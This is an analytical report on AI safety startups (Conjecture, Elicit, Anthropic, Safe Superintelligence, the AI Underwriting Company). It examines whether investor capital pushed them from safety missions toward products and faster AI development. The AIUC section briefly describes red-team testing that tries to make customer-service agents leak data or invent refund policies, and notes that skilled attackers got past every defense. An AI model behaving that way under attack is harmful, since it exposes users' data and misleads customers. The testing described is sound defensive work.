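Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, mostly with people from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models. Their April 2022 launch post, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, named investors including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture raised about $10 million that year.

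Conjecture's founders had not chosen a product. They thought a company with products could raise money quickly and still leave its researchers free, and they did not expect to need to push the frontier of AI capabilities to make a profit. They also kept unusually firm control of the company, since Leahy held the only board seat and the founders had a supermajority of the votes, which they meant to keep indefinitely.

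The next day, the founders answered questions about why they had gone to venture investors. They wanted at least $10 million to get started, while charitable funders mostly made smaller grants with more conditions. They said their strategy would have changed if those funders had offered $200 million a year for alignment work. Under the existing plan, separate teams would build software on top of the lab's own models so that products wouldn't take researchers away from alignment. The founders hoped that within five years they would be able to turn a billion dollars into many small research teams.

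In *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture said that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its main interpretability project had proposed analyzing neural networks in geometric regions called polytopes instead of neurons, and the company called the practical use of this "negligible". Fundraising had also hurt the research. Conjecture had first approached funders who specialize in alignment, which took longer than it expected, and had spent a few months tailoring its research so they could assess it more easily. It wished it had built products earlier and concentrated on venture investors.

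FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable fund had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months of operation. Conjecture wrote that money for alignment had been too scarce even before the collapse, and it set up a separately branded product arm, Lemma Labs.

### Verbalize and the 2023 critique

In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a speech-to-text product for individual subscribers. It had no obvious connection with alignment and was presumably meant to earn money.

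In June, anonymous critics from the AI safety community published a long attack on Conjecture's research, management and business plan. They estimated that a third of its staff worked on products, and thought Verbalize was easy to use but no more powerful than free tools such as OpenAI's Whisper. They also understood that venture investors owned about a third of the company. If those investors paid $10 million for their third, Conjecture was worth about $30 million. For them to make 7.5 times their money after the reference fund's dilution, Conjecture would need an exit of about $360 million. At a valuation of ten times revenue, that would require $36 million of yearly revenue, or 300,000 Verbalize subscribers paying a hypothetical $10 a month.

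The critics' main commercial argument was that if Conjecture found a better product, a competitor could copy it and run it on a stronger model from a frontier developer. Conjecture would then have to either train equally strong models, which would add to the race between developers, or rent them, which would give those developers more revenue. The critics wanted the founders' voting power to pass to an independent board if investment exceeded some threshold or there were signs that human-level AI was close.

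They also reported, from confidential sources, that Conjecture had emphasized products more to venture investors than to safety funders. A commenter who had spoken with current and former staff disagreed, saying the investors knew that the founders aimed to reduce catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't check either account.

Conjecture's executives called the post a hit piece that drew on outdated plans and private discussions with funders. The critics answered that over 90% of it came from public information and their own views. The executives did not explain how they would balance profit against safety, but they rejected the idea that investors were driving the race. They said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because the market forced them.

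### Cognitive emulation and Tactics

By then Conjecture had a new research direction called "cognitive emulation." The aim was to build AI systems whose limits people could predict, as an easier step toward full alignment. Conjecture's *Latest Articles* dates the public proposal to February 2023.

*2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) describes the method. Engineers break a mental task into simple blocks, get a mixture of language models and ordinary software to do each one without error, and then combine them. Each block has to be very reliable because errors accumulate. If each of ten blocks works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence works about 90% of the time. If each works 99.9% of the time, the sequence works about 99% of the time.

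Businesses care about the same arithmetic, and Leahy called cognitive emulation "the AI businesses actually want to buy". Conjecture had 20 staff and had begun working with its first corporate customers, whom he did not name.

Conjecture's next product, Tactics, was for programmers. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) introduced it as a platform that handles the servers, databases and logins an AI application needs. In the paper's example, a single line of code prompts a language model to name a random fluffy mammal. Customers can switch between models from different providers. Conjecture also designed a programming language for Tactics, called CTAC.

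The roadmap's safety argument starts from the observation that AI developers can make a model more capable by giving it more data, without learning anything about how it works. Engineers in most other fields can't build much beyond what they understand, because their designs fail. Leahy and Alfour wanted to add capabilities in pieces that people can read. They took inspiration from Voyager, a system in which the language model GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them for harder tasks. A person can inspect such programs before they run, while they run, or afterward from a record of what they did. But Voyager's library of programs grew messy and included, for example, one for catching exactly five fish, so a larger system would need better tools to keep it understandable.

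Tactics was the first of five phases in this plan, and the phases furthest from a product were the most relevant to safety. In the fourth phase, Conjecture hoped to train a language model on patterns of reasoning but no facts, then add facts one at a time and check what the model had learned from each. The company couldn't afford to do this and invited readers to fund it. In the meantime, its researchers worked on predicting what existing models would learn from additional training.

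The newest posts on Conjecture's home page are two tutorials from December 2024 on making small AI games with Tactics. On an undated product page, Conjecture seeks partners for the platform and promises that they can review every step of an automated process. Leahy remained chief executive until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

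### Why Conjecture changed

Investors had little formal power over Conjecture and held no board seats when it launched. Before choosing a product, the founders had announced that they intended to sell general software. In October 2023, the company proposed a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development outside a single multinational institution, which an investor seeking rapid growth would be unlikely to request.

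The company still needed money. If each of its 22 or so employees cost $200,000 a year, the $10 million would have lasted a little over two years, not counting computing. The critics reported that Conjecture had tried to raise another round from investors sympathetic to AI safety, mostly failed, and turned further toward ordinary venture capital. Its growth slowed in 2023. A founder who is short of money may look for a bigger market even if no investor demands it.

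Alignment funders were in effect Conjecture's first customers, since nobody else was likely to pay for research on polytopes. The best-documented reason Conjecture put more emphasis on products is that these funders were unwilling to support it at the scale it wanted. Conjecture itself described the funding shortage only months after it was founded.

Conjecture's founders also changed their views on safety. Leahy dates the first ideas behind cognitive emulation to the late summer of 2022, before the company began building its product team. That date comes from a later account, but the February 2023 proposal also came a year before Leahy announced the first corporate customers. Many interpretability researchers left after the change, which suggests that it affected the research itself and not just how it was described.

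Lee Sharkey led Conjecture's December 2022 report on sparse autoencoders, tools that Goodfire and others later used to separate the concepts in a neural network. Conjecture was therefore early to interpretability, a field in which Goodfire would raise $207 million from investors. A company that followed only investors' tastes might have stayed in the field, although few could have predicted in early 2023 how popular it would become.

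Conjecture went from transcription to automation for large companies to a platform for programmers in about two years, and many startups change as much. Leahy and Alfour say Tactics came out of their own frustration, because poor infrastructure had slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas had. Products often start this way, but this origin also helps explain why so much of Tactics deals with databases and logins.

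Conjecture needed a product because it was short of research money, and it intended that product to make AI more controllable because its view of safety had changed. These two factors explain most of its history. Direct pressure from investors is the explanation with the least support.

### Elicit and the theory behind it

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought in 2017 to study how machine learning could support human reasoning. According to Longterm Wiki, he and Jungwon Byun started Elicit inside Ought in 2021, using factored cognition, which means breaking complex reasoning into smaller steps that someone can check.

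Suppose an AI system reads 200 studies and recommends a treatment. A doctor may not have time to repeat the work, but can check whether a particular study was relevant, whether the system copied its result correctly, and whether the conclusion follows from the results. If the same approach worked on harder questions, people could supervise an AI system whose final answers they could not judge directly. Conjecture's cognitive emulation relies on a similar idea, though it focuses more on controlling what the system does than on improving what its user believes.

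In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation and transferred most of its staff there. Ought (2023) says that three independent directors made the decision: the AI researchers Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, and Owen Cotton-Barratt. None had a conflict of interest in the new company, and they had legal advice and an outside valuation. They thought Elicit could raise more money and grow faster as a company.

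Elicit took over Ought's mission of making sure that progress in machine learning helps people find good answers to hard questions. Ought's directors added that it might be important to keep this ability as advanced as technology allows at any time. Few safety missions give an organization such a direct reason to grow, because building the best reasoning tools in the world means keeping up with companies that spend far more, whereas an organization that wants to test ten frontier models can stay small.

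Ought kept a stake in Elicit, and the directors considered the sale financially sensible because of that stake's value. If Elicit does well, Ought may resume its own work. Ought did not disclose the size of its stake. If it was 10% after the seed round, selling 18% of the company in a Series A, followed by the reference fund's three dilutions, would reduce it to about 5%. A $2 billion sale would then pay Ought roughly $100 million for new research. The stake therefore gives Ought, a charity, a financial reason to want Elicit to become a venture-sized success.

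### Elicit's customers

Elicit raised $9 million in a seed round led by Fifty Years, which later led Apollo's. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis, also invested. More than 200,000 researchers were using the product each month, including people at universities, Genentech, Novartis and OpenAI. Elicit could find papers, extract information from them and organize it by concept, for example by listing every reported effect of creatine.

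Elicit raised a $22 million Series A in February 2025, bringing its total raised to $33 million. If it sold 18% of the company, the median Series A share in Walker's 2026 figures, it was worth about $122 million after the round. The new investors would need an exit of about $1.5 billion to make 7.5 times their money.

Elicit now counts more than two million researchers as users. It searches over 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trial records. The basic version is free. Individuals can pay $12 or $49 a month, and teams pay $79 a month per person. To be worth $1.5 billion at ten times revenue, Elicit would need $150 million a year in revenue, or about 255,000 subscribers at $49 a month. That is about an eighth of its users, although some of the two million have probably tried it only once. At $12 a month, it would need just over a million subscribers.

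Elicit could therefore reach the size its investors need without leaving scientific research, though it has more reason to favor researchers who can pay. The clinical trial records suit drug companies and people who review medical evidence, who can pay much more than graduate students. Favoring these customers would change which researchers benefit most, but it could also improve the product's accuracy, since mistakes in medicine can have serious consequences.

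### Why Elicit changed less than it seems

Investors can't have chosen Elicit's original product, because the nonprofit Ought built it two years before the seed round. They may have influenced later additions, such as automated research agents and team plans. These features would probably appeal to investors, but also to many users, and no public evidence links them to a board's demands.

There is also little evidence that Ought tried to sell an earlier idea and failed. It was a nonprofit research group, and Elicit attracted users while it was still part of Ought. Ought said it spun Elicit out because a company could raise more money for a product that was already growing.

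The stated missions are nearly the same. Ought wanted to help people answer challenging questions, and the new company wanted to "scale up good reasoning", starting with researchers. Almost any good research tool would satisfy these descriptions, so it is hard to say what would count as drift. One clear sign would be producing answers faster by dropping the steps that users can check. Another would be a move into general business writing, where a persuasive answer may sell better than a correct one.

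Most of Elicit's additions, such as new databases and new ways to search them, are ordinary development for a successful product. Ought changed more, as it expected to do very little for several years after the sale. Apollo kept its safety research going with charitable money when it became a company, whereas Ought put nearly everything into Elicit, so Ought's theory of safety now depends on how one company develops its product.

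### What revenue can check

The general argument against for-profit safety work is that customers pull a company away from its aims. One critic says that a nonprofit structure distorts an organization's aims slightly and a for-profit structure distorts them massively, because customers want to improve their own lives right away and usually don't care whether a purchase improves the world. A company's ability to move fast then doesn't help, since it may be moving in the wrong direction.

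Defenders reply that selling a product quickly shows founders whether people want it. A research group funded by grants can work on the wrong problem for years as long as it persuades grantmakers, who review it perhaps once a year and may find its effects hard to measure. One defender, who was building a safety company, went further and argued that mission drift can be good when the original mission was a mistake.

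Conjecture is strong evidence for the claim about grantmakers. It admitted that it had spent months fitting its research to funders' tastes, an admission that did some harm to its reputation. It has made no comparable admission about its venture investors. But even without customers, Conjecture concluded that its polytope research had little practical use. Careful researchers can notice that they are pursuing the wrong research, though they have less reason to do so while they keep receiving grants.

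Sales of Verbalize, Conjecture's transcription tool, would have shown whether people liked it or preferred a competing tool, but would have given Conjecture no evidence about how to control advanced AI. Profits from Verbalize could have paid for alignment research, but Conjecture would still have needed another way to test that research.

Elicit can learn more from its sales, because a scientist who keeps finding errors may cancel. But sales don't show whether users reason better, since a scientist might renew because Elicit saves time, while checking its sources less carefully each month. Elicit could test its theory more directly by giving researchers questions with known answers and planting errors in some of the reasoning steps it shows them. If they caught the errors more often than people who saw only a finished answer, that would be evidence for factored cognition.

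Revenue is most informative about safety when customers often suffer from the same failures that worry safety researchers. A company using cognitive emulation to process invoices would soon notice if the system ignored instructions. Revenue is less informative about rare failures. Suppose a safeguard is meant to prevent an accident that would otherwise affect one customer in a thousand each year. Even if the safeguard did nothing, a startup with 50 customers would have a 95% chance of seeing no such accident in a year, so its renewals would probably be about the same whether or not the safeguard worked.

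### Whether drift is a pattern

Critics also think founders drift without noticing. According to one person who had worked on such a startup, the founders are too busy to set up an independent board, so they build a prototype first. If it succeeds, they have even less time, and they hire people to improve the product. Eventually the company is advancing AI capabilities without any identifiable decision to do so.

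Conjecture took the first step on this path, since its board consisted of one founder. But it announced its changes of direction and gave reasons for them, so it knew it was changing course. One of those reasons, Leahy's claim that the safest design was also what businesses wanted, is the kind of convenient argument that Hobbhahn warned about. In Leahy's favor, the safety proposal came before the corporate customers. But most of what Tactics offered in 2024 would have been just as useful to a programmer with no interest in safety.

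By the end of 2024, Tactics was running on other companies' models, and Conjecture's researchers preferred adapting existing models to training new ones. The critics of 2023 had expected Conjecture to respond to commercial trouble by training ever larger language models. An undated description by Conjecture does mention building its own "state of the art LLMs", but the company had planned from the start to train such models without advancing the frontier. The critics had also raised the possibility that Conjecture would end up sending revenue to frontier developers, which was closer to what happened.

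How much this matters depends on how harmful failure is. The defender who was building a safety company conceded that a failed nonprofit mostly wastes time, while a company can gather large resources and misuse them. But the same defender cited estimates that AI safety gets about one dollar for every 250 spent on capabilities, and concluded that the field should accept more risk for a chance of large benefits. Another supporter of safety startups guessed that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5% while roughly halving progress on safety. These are rough guesses, but any harm from Conjecture or Elicit appears small. Their combined funding of about $43 million is tiny by frontier developers' standards. OpenAI's staff have used Elicit, so it may speed up some AI research, but it may also speed up research in every other field it covers. The argument is weaker for a safety company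 that becomes a frontier developer, as Anthropic did.

Defenders say there are too few examples to prove that safety companies usually drift. Two clear cases would be fairly strong evidence if someone had picked the companies at random, because the chance that both had drifted would be 56% if three quarters of safety companies drift, but only 6% if a quarter do. However, people discuss Conjecture because it changed direction, and Elicit is not a clear case of drift.

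A fair test would also need nonprofits for comparison. Ought went from studying reasoning to building a research assistant in 2021, when it was a nonprofit with no investors. If Elicit's product counts as drift, then so does this change at a nonprofit.

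## Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence: safety-founded companies in the market for general AI

Conjecture raised about $10 million in its first year. Anthropic, which a group from OpenAI had founded a year before Conjecture out of a similar concern about AI risk, raised $704 million in its first two rounds. By late November 2026 it was a listed company worth about $1.5 trillion. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), founded in 2024, reached a valuation of $32 billion without a product. Anthropic and SSI both pursued general AI, which could in principle do any work that people now do on a computer, so investors don't have to ask whether the market is big enough.

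### Anthropic's growth since 2021

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with at least nine colleagues to start Anthropic. In May 2021, the company called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said it would develop large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust" (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had funded AI safety work for years, led its $124 million Series A. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) lists Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led the $580 million Series B, when Anthropic had about 40 staff.

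The table gives some of the later steps. The 2021 valuation is from Longterm Wiki, which gives no source for it. The 2025 and November 2026 figures are from Faisal (2026), *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, and the May 2026 figures are from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
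| May 2021 (Series A) | $124m | $550m |
| March 2025 (Series E) | $3.5bn | $61.5bn |
| May 2026 (Series H) | $65bn | $965bn |
| November 2026 (stock-market listing) | $81.3bn | about $1.5tn |

Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reports a valuation of $1.3 trillion at the first day's closing price of $97 a share, while another report puts it at $1.6 trillion at the end of the first week. The difference probably depends on whether the share count includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

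Revenue grew even faster than the valuation. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in January 2024 at about $87 million. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times annual revenue at that quarterly pace.

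Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the charge to the rising value of Anthropic's stock and calculates that the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months.

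### What Anthropic sells

Anthropic's income comes mainly from businesses that pay to use its Claude models. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* credits much of the growth in 2026 to Claude Code, a tool that writes software. *Anthropic confirms IPO in November with a $2tn valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that two customers supplied almost a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025.

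None of these accounts mentions income from safety tools sold separately. If such tools had brought in 1% of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, they would have earned $332 million, more than three times the annual recurring revenue of Alice, the largest of the testing firms described earlier. Safety work may still help Anthropic sell Claude, since a bank would rather use a model that follows instructions. But the bank pays for the work Claude does, so Anthropic's revenue is poor evidence of how large a market for safety tools could become.

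### What the 2021 round would have returned

A Series A investor has gained from the rise in Anthropic's value but lost some of that gain to dilution. Faisal reports that investors who bought at $61.5 billion in March 2025 had about 15 times their money after the listing, a return that already reflects dilution after their purchase.

For the earlier part we need an assumption. Anthropic sold new shares several times between the Series A and the end of the March 2025 round. Six sales at the reference fund's 14.5% dilution would have left early investors with about 39% of their original percentage, so call it 40%. The multiple is then

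($61.5bn ÷ $0.55bn) × 0.4 × 15 ≈ 670

The whole $124 million round would be worth about $83 billion. The multiple would be about 1,000 if early investors kept 60% of their original percentage stake, and about 500 if they kept 30%. If they kept 40% but the starting valuation was $1 billion, the multiple would fall to about 370. These are paper values for an investor who never sold. Any of these multiples would put the round among the best venture investments of the past two decades, according to Farina and colleagues' figures.

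### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their launch statement promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business model that would insulate safety and progress from short-term commercial pressures. SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

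Reuters reported in September 2024 that SSI, which had about ten employees, had raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia were among the investors. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that SSI had raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation. Meta tried to buy the company that year and hired Gross after Sutskever refused to sell.

Investors could rationally pay these prices for a very small chance of an enormous return. Suppose SSI ends up worth either $1.5 trillion, like Anthropic, or nothing, and later funding rounds halve each investor's percentage stake.

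| Valuation at purchase | Return if SSI succeeds | Chance of success needed to break even on average | Chance needed to triple the money on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | 150x | 0.7% | 2% |
| $32bn | 23x | 4.3% | 13% |

OpenAI was already worth far more than $5 billion in 2024, though nobody could have known then that Anthropic would reach $1.5 trillion. The investors also had some protection if the plan failed, because Meta's approach showed that a rich company might pay for the researchers alone.

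Demanding a large market is different from demanding early revenue. SSI's investors evidently didn't need early revenue, and they accepted a promise to ignore customers for years because success would be worth so much. A team that promised to spend five years on a tool for ten frontier developers would be asking for the same patience but offering a far smaller reward.

Sutskever softened this promise a little in a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said SSI might change its plan to go straight to superintelligence, either because the work could take a long time or because it is useful for people to see powerful AI in the world. Asked how SSI would make money, he said the answer would reveal itself and that the company was concentrating on research for now. SSI doesn't publish accounts, so its position in late 2026 is much harder to judge than Anthropic's, and its $32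 billion valuation is more than a year and a half old.

### Did capital change Anthropic's course?

Critics of Anthropic say that a company founded on safety needed ever more capital and ended up speeding up AI to get it. They can point to a change in how it releases models. Singh's *Anthropic* reports that the founders kept Claude from the public before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 because they feared starting a race. Anthropic now depends on frequent releases. Azhar's *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026) found that more than 80% of its revenue comes from models six months old or less. If it stopped releasing new models for a year, it could lose much of its income to competitors.

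Anthropic's spending commitments make a pause even harder. It has committed to spend nearly $900 billion, mostly on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. It can pay only if it keeps growing. Mowshowitz concludes from the document Anthropic filed before its listing that the company's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. He also finds that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

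Anthropic's defenders reply that the founders always meant to sell general models. In the 2021 announcement, quoted by MergerLinks, Dario Amodei said the goal was research that would let Anthropic build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them. Members of the team had already worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The defenders argue that sales pay for safety research on the most capable models, and that a leading developer has more influence on governments and rivals than an outside research group.

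Anthropic's revenue is on a different scale from grants. The company now takes in as much in about four hours as FTX's charitable fund gave AI safety projects in six months. Some of that money reaches other safety-founded companies, since Anthropic has paid Irregular for tests and bought shares in Goodfire. Revenue figures don't show how much Anthropic spends on its own safety research.

Investors' formal power is also limited. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and that a trust chooses most of the directors. Tallinn, who led the first investment round, is not asking for faster growth. He told the BBC in December 2026 that AI training "needs to stop", according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*. But the founders still need investors to buy new shares, and Tallinn's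 money would not have covered a week of Anthropic's current computing.

Amodei's statement settles part of the dispute, because it shows that the founders already planned to deploy general AI before any large venture fund became a shareholder. It doesn't show that they planned to release a stronger model every few months. Amodei also said that Anthropic expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", which would fit a slower plan equally well. So the founders may have chosen the market, while the cost of competing in it determined how quickly Anthropic released new models.

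Anthropic's internal plans from 2021 and 2022 would be the most useful evidence of why the company took its present course. If they already forecast frontier models, large sales and computing bills in the billions, the founders chose this course knowingly. If they described small research models and occasional releases, capital and competition probably changed it. Later decisions would help too, especially those in which safety and revenue conflicted. Long, expensive delays for safety reasons would support the company's defenders. The critics would have a stronger case if safety commitments weakened shortly before funding rounds, or if the share of computing used for safety research fell as revenue grew.

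Anthropic's founders could have followed their plan exactly and still sped up AI development without meaning to. To find out, one would need to know whether OpenAI and Google released their own models sooner because of Claude, and whether they adopted safety practices because Anthropic had them first.

### The comparison effect

Anthropic's success may also affect unrelated safety companies by changing what investors and founders count as a good result. Two of Goodfire's backers, Lightspeed and Menlo, now each hold Anthropic shares worth about $25 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). Even if Menlo had bought all of Goodfire's Series A, it would have received about $1.1 billion from a $5 billion sale of Goodfire to OpenAI, which is less than it would gain from a 5% rise in Anthropic's share price.

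The gap is just as wide for the reference fund. A $200 million sale of a safety company pays it $25 million. If it had put its usual $16 million into Anthropic's Series A, that stake would now be worth about $10.7 billion, or 43 times the size of the fund. For a 12.5% stake in a safety tool company to be worth as much, the company would have to be valued at about $86 billion, which would require $8.6 billion in yearly sales at ten times revenue.

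Investors also did not have to invest early to earn large returns. Notable Capital, a firm that mostly backs young companies, put about 10% of the American part of its fund into Anthropic in March 2025, at by far the highest valuation it had ever paid. That investment has grown fifteenfold and is now worth one and a half times that entire part of the fund. Sound Ventures invested about $435 million and had a stake worth $7 billion at the time of the listing (John, 2026, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*).

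A perfectly rational investor would ignore these results and compare a new safety startup only with others a fund could back today, since nobody can still buy Anthropic shares at a $550 million valuation. But venture partners have to raise their next fund from limited partners who have seen the results. Founders and the engineers they hope to hire make comparisons too. A founder who sold 10% of a $200 million company would make $20 million, while each of Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth about $23 billion after the first day of trading.

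There is no public record of a fund turning down a safety tool because the tool could not match Anthropic, so the effect is an inference from incentives. It also can't explain much of what happened before 2023, when Anthropic had little revenue. Conjecture chose to build products in 2022 without that example. Comparing safety startups' investor presentations from before and after Anthropic's rise would be a better test, and the evidence would be strongest if the same founders described a much larger market the second time.

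Anthropic's example could help some safety founders raise money, because investors now know that people worried about AI risk can build a very valuable company. Founders who can describe a similarly large market are most likely to benefit. A team making a monitoring tool for ten AI developers gains less from the comparison and may be tempted to present the tool as the first step toward something much bigger.

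The same wealth could make such a team less dependent on venture funds. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026) values the founders' combined holdings at just over $160 billion at the first day's close, which would make the pledges worth about $128 billion. It also predicts that employees will give large sums to causes that include AI safety. The founders' pledges aren't binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*. But if the founders gave 1% of the pledged amount to small safety companies and research groups, that would be about $1.3 billion, more than six times what Goodfire has raised from investors.

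## The AI Underwriting Company: insurance and certification for AI agents

Rune Kvist joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product hire. He later co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Almost any business that builds or uses agents could be a customer, so AIUC can pursue a very large market while selling something meant to make AI safer. It is less clear which dangers AIUC has a reason to prevent, because insurers profit by reducing losses they can measure, and the worst AI accidents would cost more than any policy pays.

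### From a test to an insurance policy

AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, has 50 requirements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview whose host had invested in the company, Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani said they had consulted more than 500 people, including security chiefs and lawyers at large companies. They explained that much of the standard requires disclosure instead of setting a pass mark, because a hospital and a retailer can tolerate different risks.

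Suppose a startup sells a customer service agent to banks. AIUC compares the startup's safeguards with the standard and estimates how much work remains. Auditors review its code and policies, such as its incident response plan, and testers try to make the agent leak data or invent a refund policy. The startup fixes the problems they find, and the testers try again. Kvist said that some attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round and that fixes can often cut that rate by 90%, which would leave 2.5%. But real attackers adapt to new defenses, and the host cited research in which skilled people got past every defense they faced.

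The certificate lasts a year and requires new tests every quarter. The startup pays for it, and prices run from five figures to six.

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, which barely exist for AI agents, so AIUC gives them test results instead. If an insurer estimates from those results that a data leak costing $2 million has a 4% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $80,000 a year. The insurer charges more than that to cover its expenses, its profit and the uncertainty in the estimate. If better safeguards halved the chance of a leak, the expected loss would fall by $40,000 and the insured startup could ask for a lower premium.

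AIUC plans to work as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for established insurers, which carry the risk and pay the claims. Dattani said the insurers would pay AIUC based on their profit from the policies, but gave no percentage.

Suppose customers pay $100 million in premiums, claims cost $50 million and the insurers' expenses are $20 million. If AIUC receives half of the remaining $30 million, it keeps 15% of premiums. If claims rise to $70 million, it keeps 5%, and at $80 million it gets nothing. It still gets nothing if claims reach $800 million, and the insurers bear the extra loss. AIUC's income is therefore somewhat like a venture firm's carried interest. However, Kvist pointed out that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business.

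### Investors, customers and aims

AIUC raised a $15 million seed round in June 2025. Nat Friedman, who had also backed Conjecture, led it through his firm NFDG (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The venture firms Emergence and Terrain and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also invested. Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years, so he wanted the product before he met the company, and there is no sign that the founders had to be talked into building it.

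In September 2026, Neely put the company's funding at $40 million but did not say whether that includes the seed round (*AIUC $40m*, 2026). AIUC has not announced a valuation.

AIUC issued its first policy in February 2026 to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations. There appears to be no public count of policies sold since. AIUC has also worked with Intercom and Ada, which make customer service agents, and with the coding company Cognition. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC offered cover of up to $50 million at its launch and said that "the world's most trusted insurers" stood behind it, but AIUC did not name them.

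The founders are concerned about much more than refund policies. Dattani had been chief operating officer of METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models. In the podcast, Kvist talked about terrorists using AI to create a virus and about smarter systems committing fraud on the scale of Enron. The founders argue that safety and progress reinforce each other, just as a helmet and seatbelt let a racing driver take corners faster. Emergence's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* emphasizes progress more and describes a potential "adoption layer for AI agents".

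### A market that grows with AI use

AIUC's customers buy a certificate or a policy mainly because it helps them sell. AIUC told Insurance Journal (2025) that businesses hesitate to use agents because they don't know which ones to trust or who will be responsible if something goes wrong. A startup selling agents can address both concerns with an audit report and an insurer's promise to pay. The startup pays for these with money it would otherwise spend on winning customers, so AIUC can sell to companies that have no safety budget.

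The amount at risk also grows as agents take on more work. If businesses spent $130 billion a year on agents and paid 1% of that for insurance, premiums would total $1.3 billion. A firm that tests models for frontier developers does not grow automatically as agents do more work.

Other insurers' caution may increase demand for AIUC's insurance, because businesses need separate cover when ordinary policies exclude AI. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for AI-related claims. But the same caution could make it hard for AIUC to find partners. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Geneva Association found in 2025 that generative AI did not meet three of the nine criteria insurers use to decide whether they can insure a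 risk, and had difficulty meeting five more.

Kvist predicted that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030, about 33 times the size of the worldwide cyber insurance market in 2024. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data leaks, took decades to reach roughly $15 billion in yearly premiums that year, according to industry estimates.

AIUC could become large enough for a venture fund with far less. The table shows the premiums that would bring in $200 million a year if AIUC earned nothing from certificates. At ten times revenue, that would be enough for the reference fund's $2 billion exit.

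| Share of premiums AIUC keeps | Yearly premiums needed | Compared with cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2bn | 13% |
| 15% | $1.3bn | 9% |
| 25% | $800m | 5% |

At a 15% share, AIUC would need 0.3% of Kvist's predicted market, or 9% of a market the size of cyber insurance. Winning 9% would be hard for a new company, but it wouldn't require AI insurance to outgrow every comparable market. Certificates could also add revenue, but people do much of the auditing, so the margins would probably be closer to a testing firm's.

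AIUC has rivals in this market. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) describes a new startup, and *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a policy for small and medium-sized businesses. If a rival offered similar cover without a demanding audit, AIUC would be under pressure to ask less of its customers.

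### Who checks the certificate

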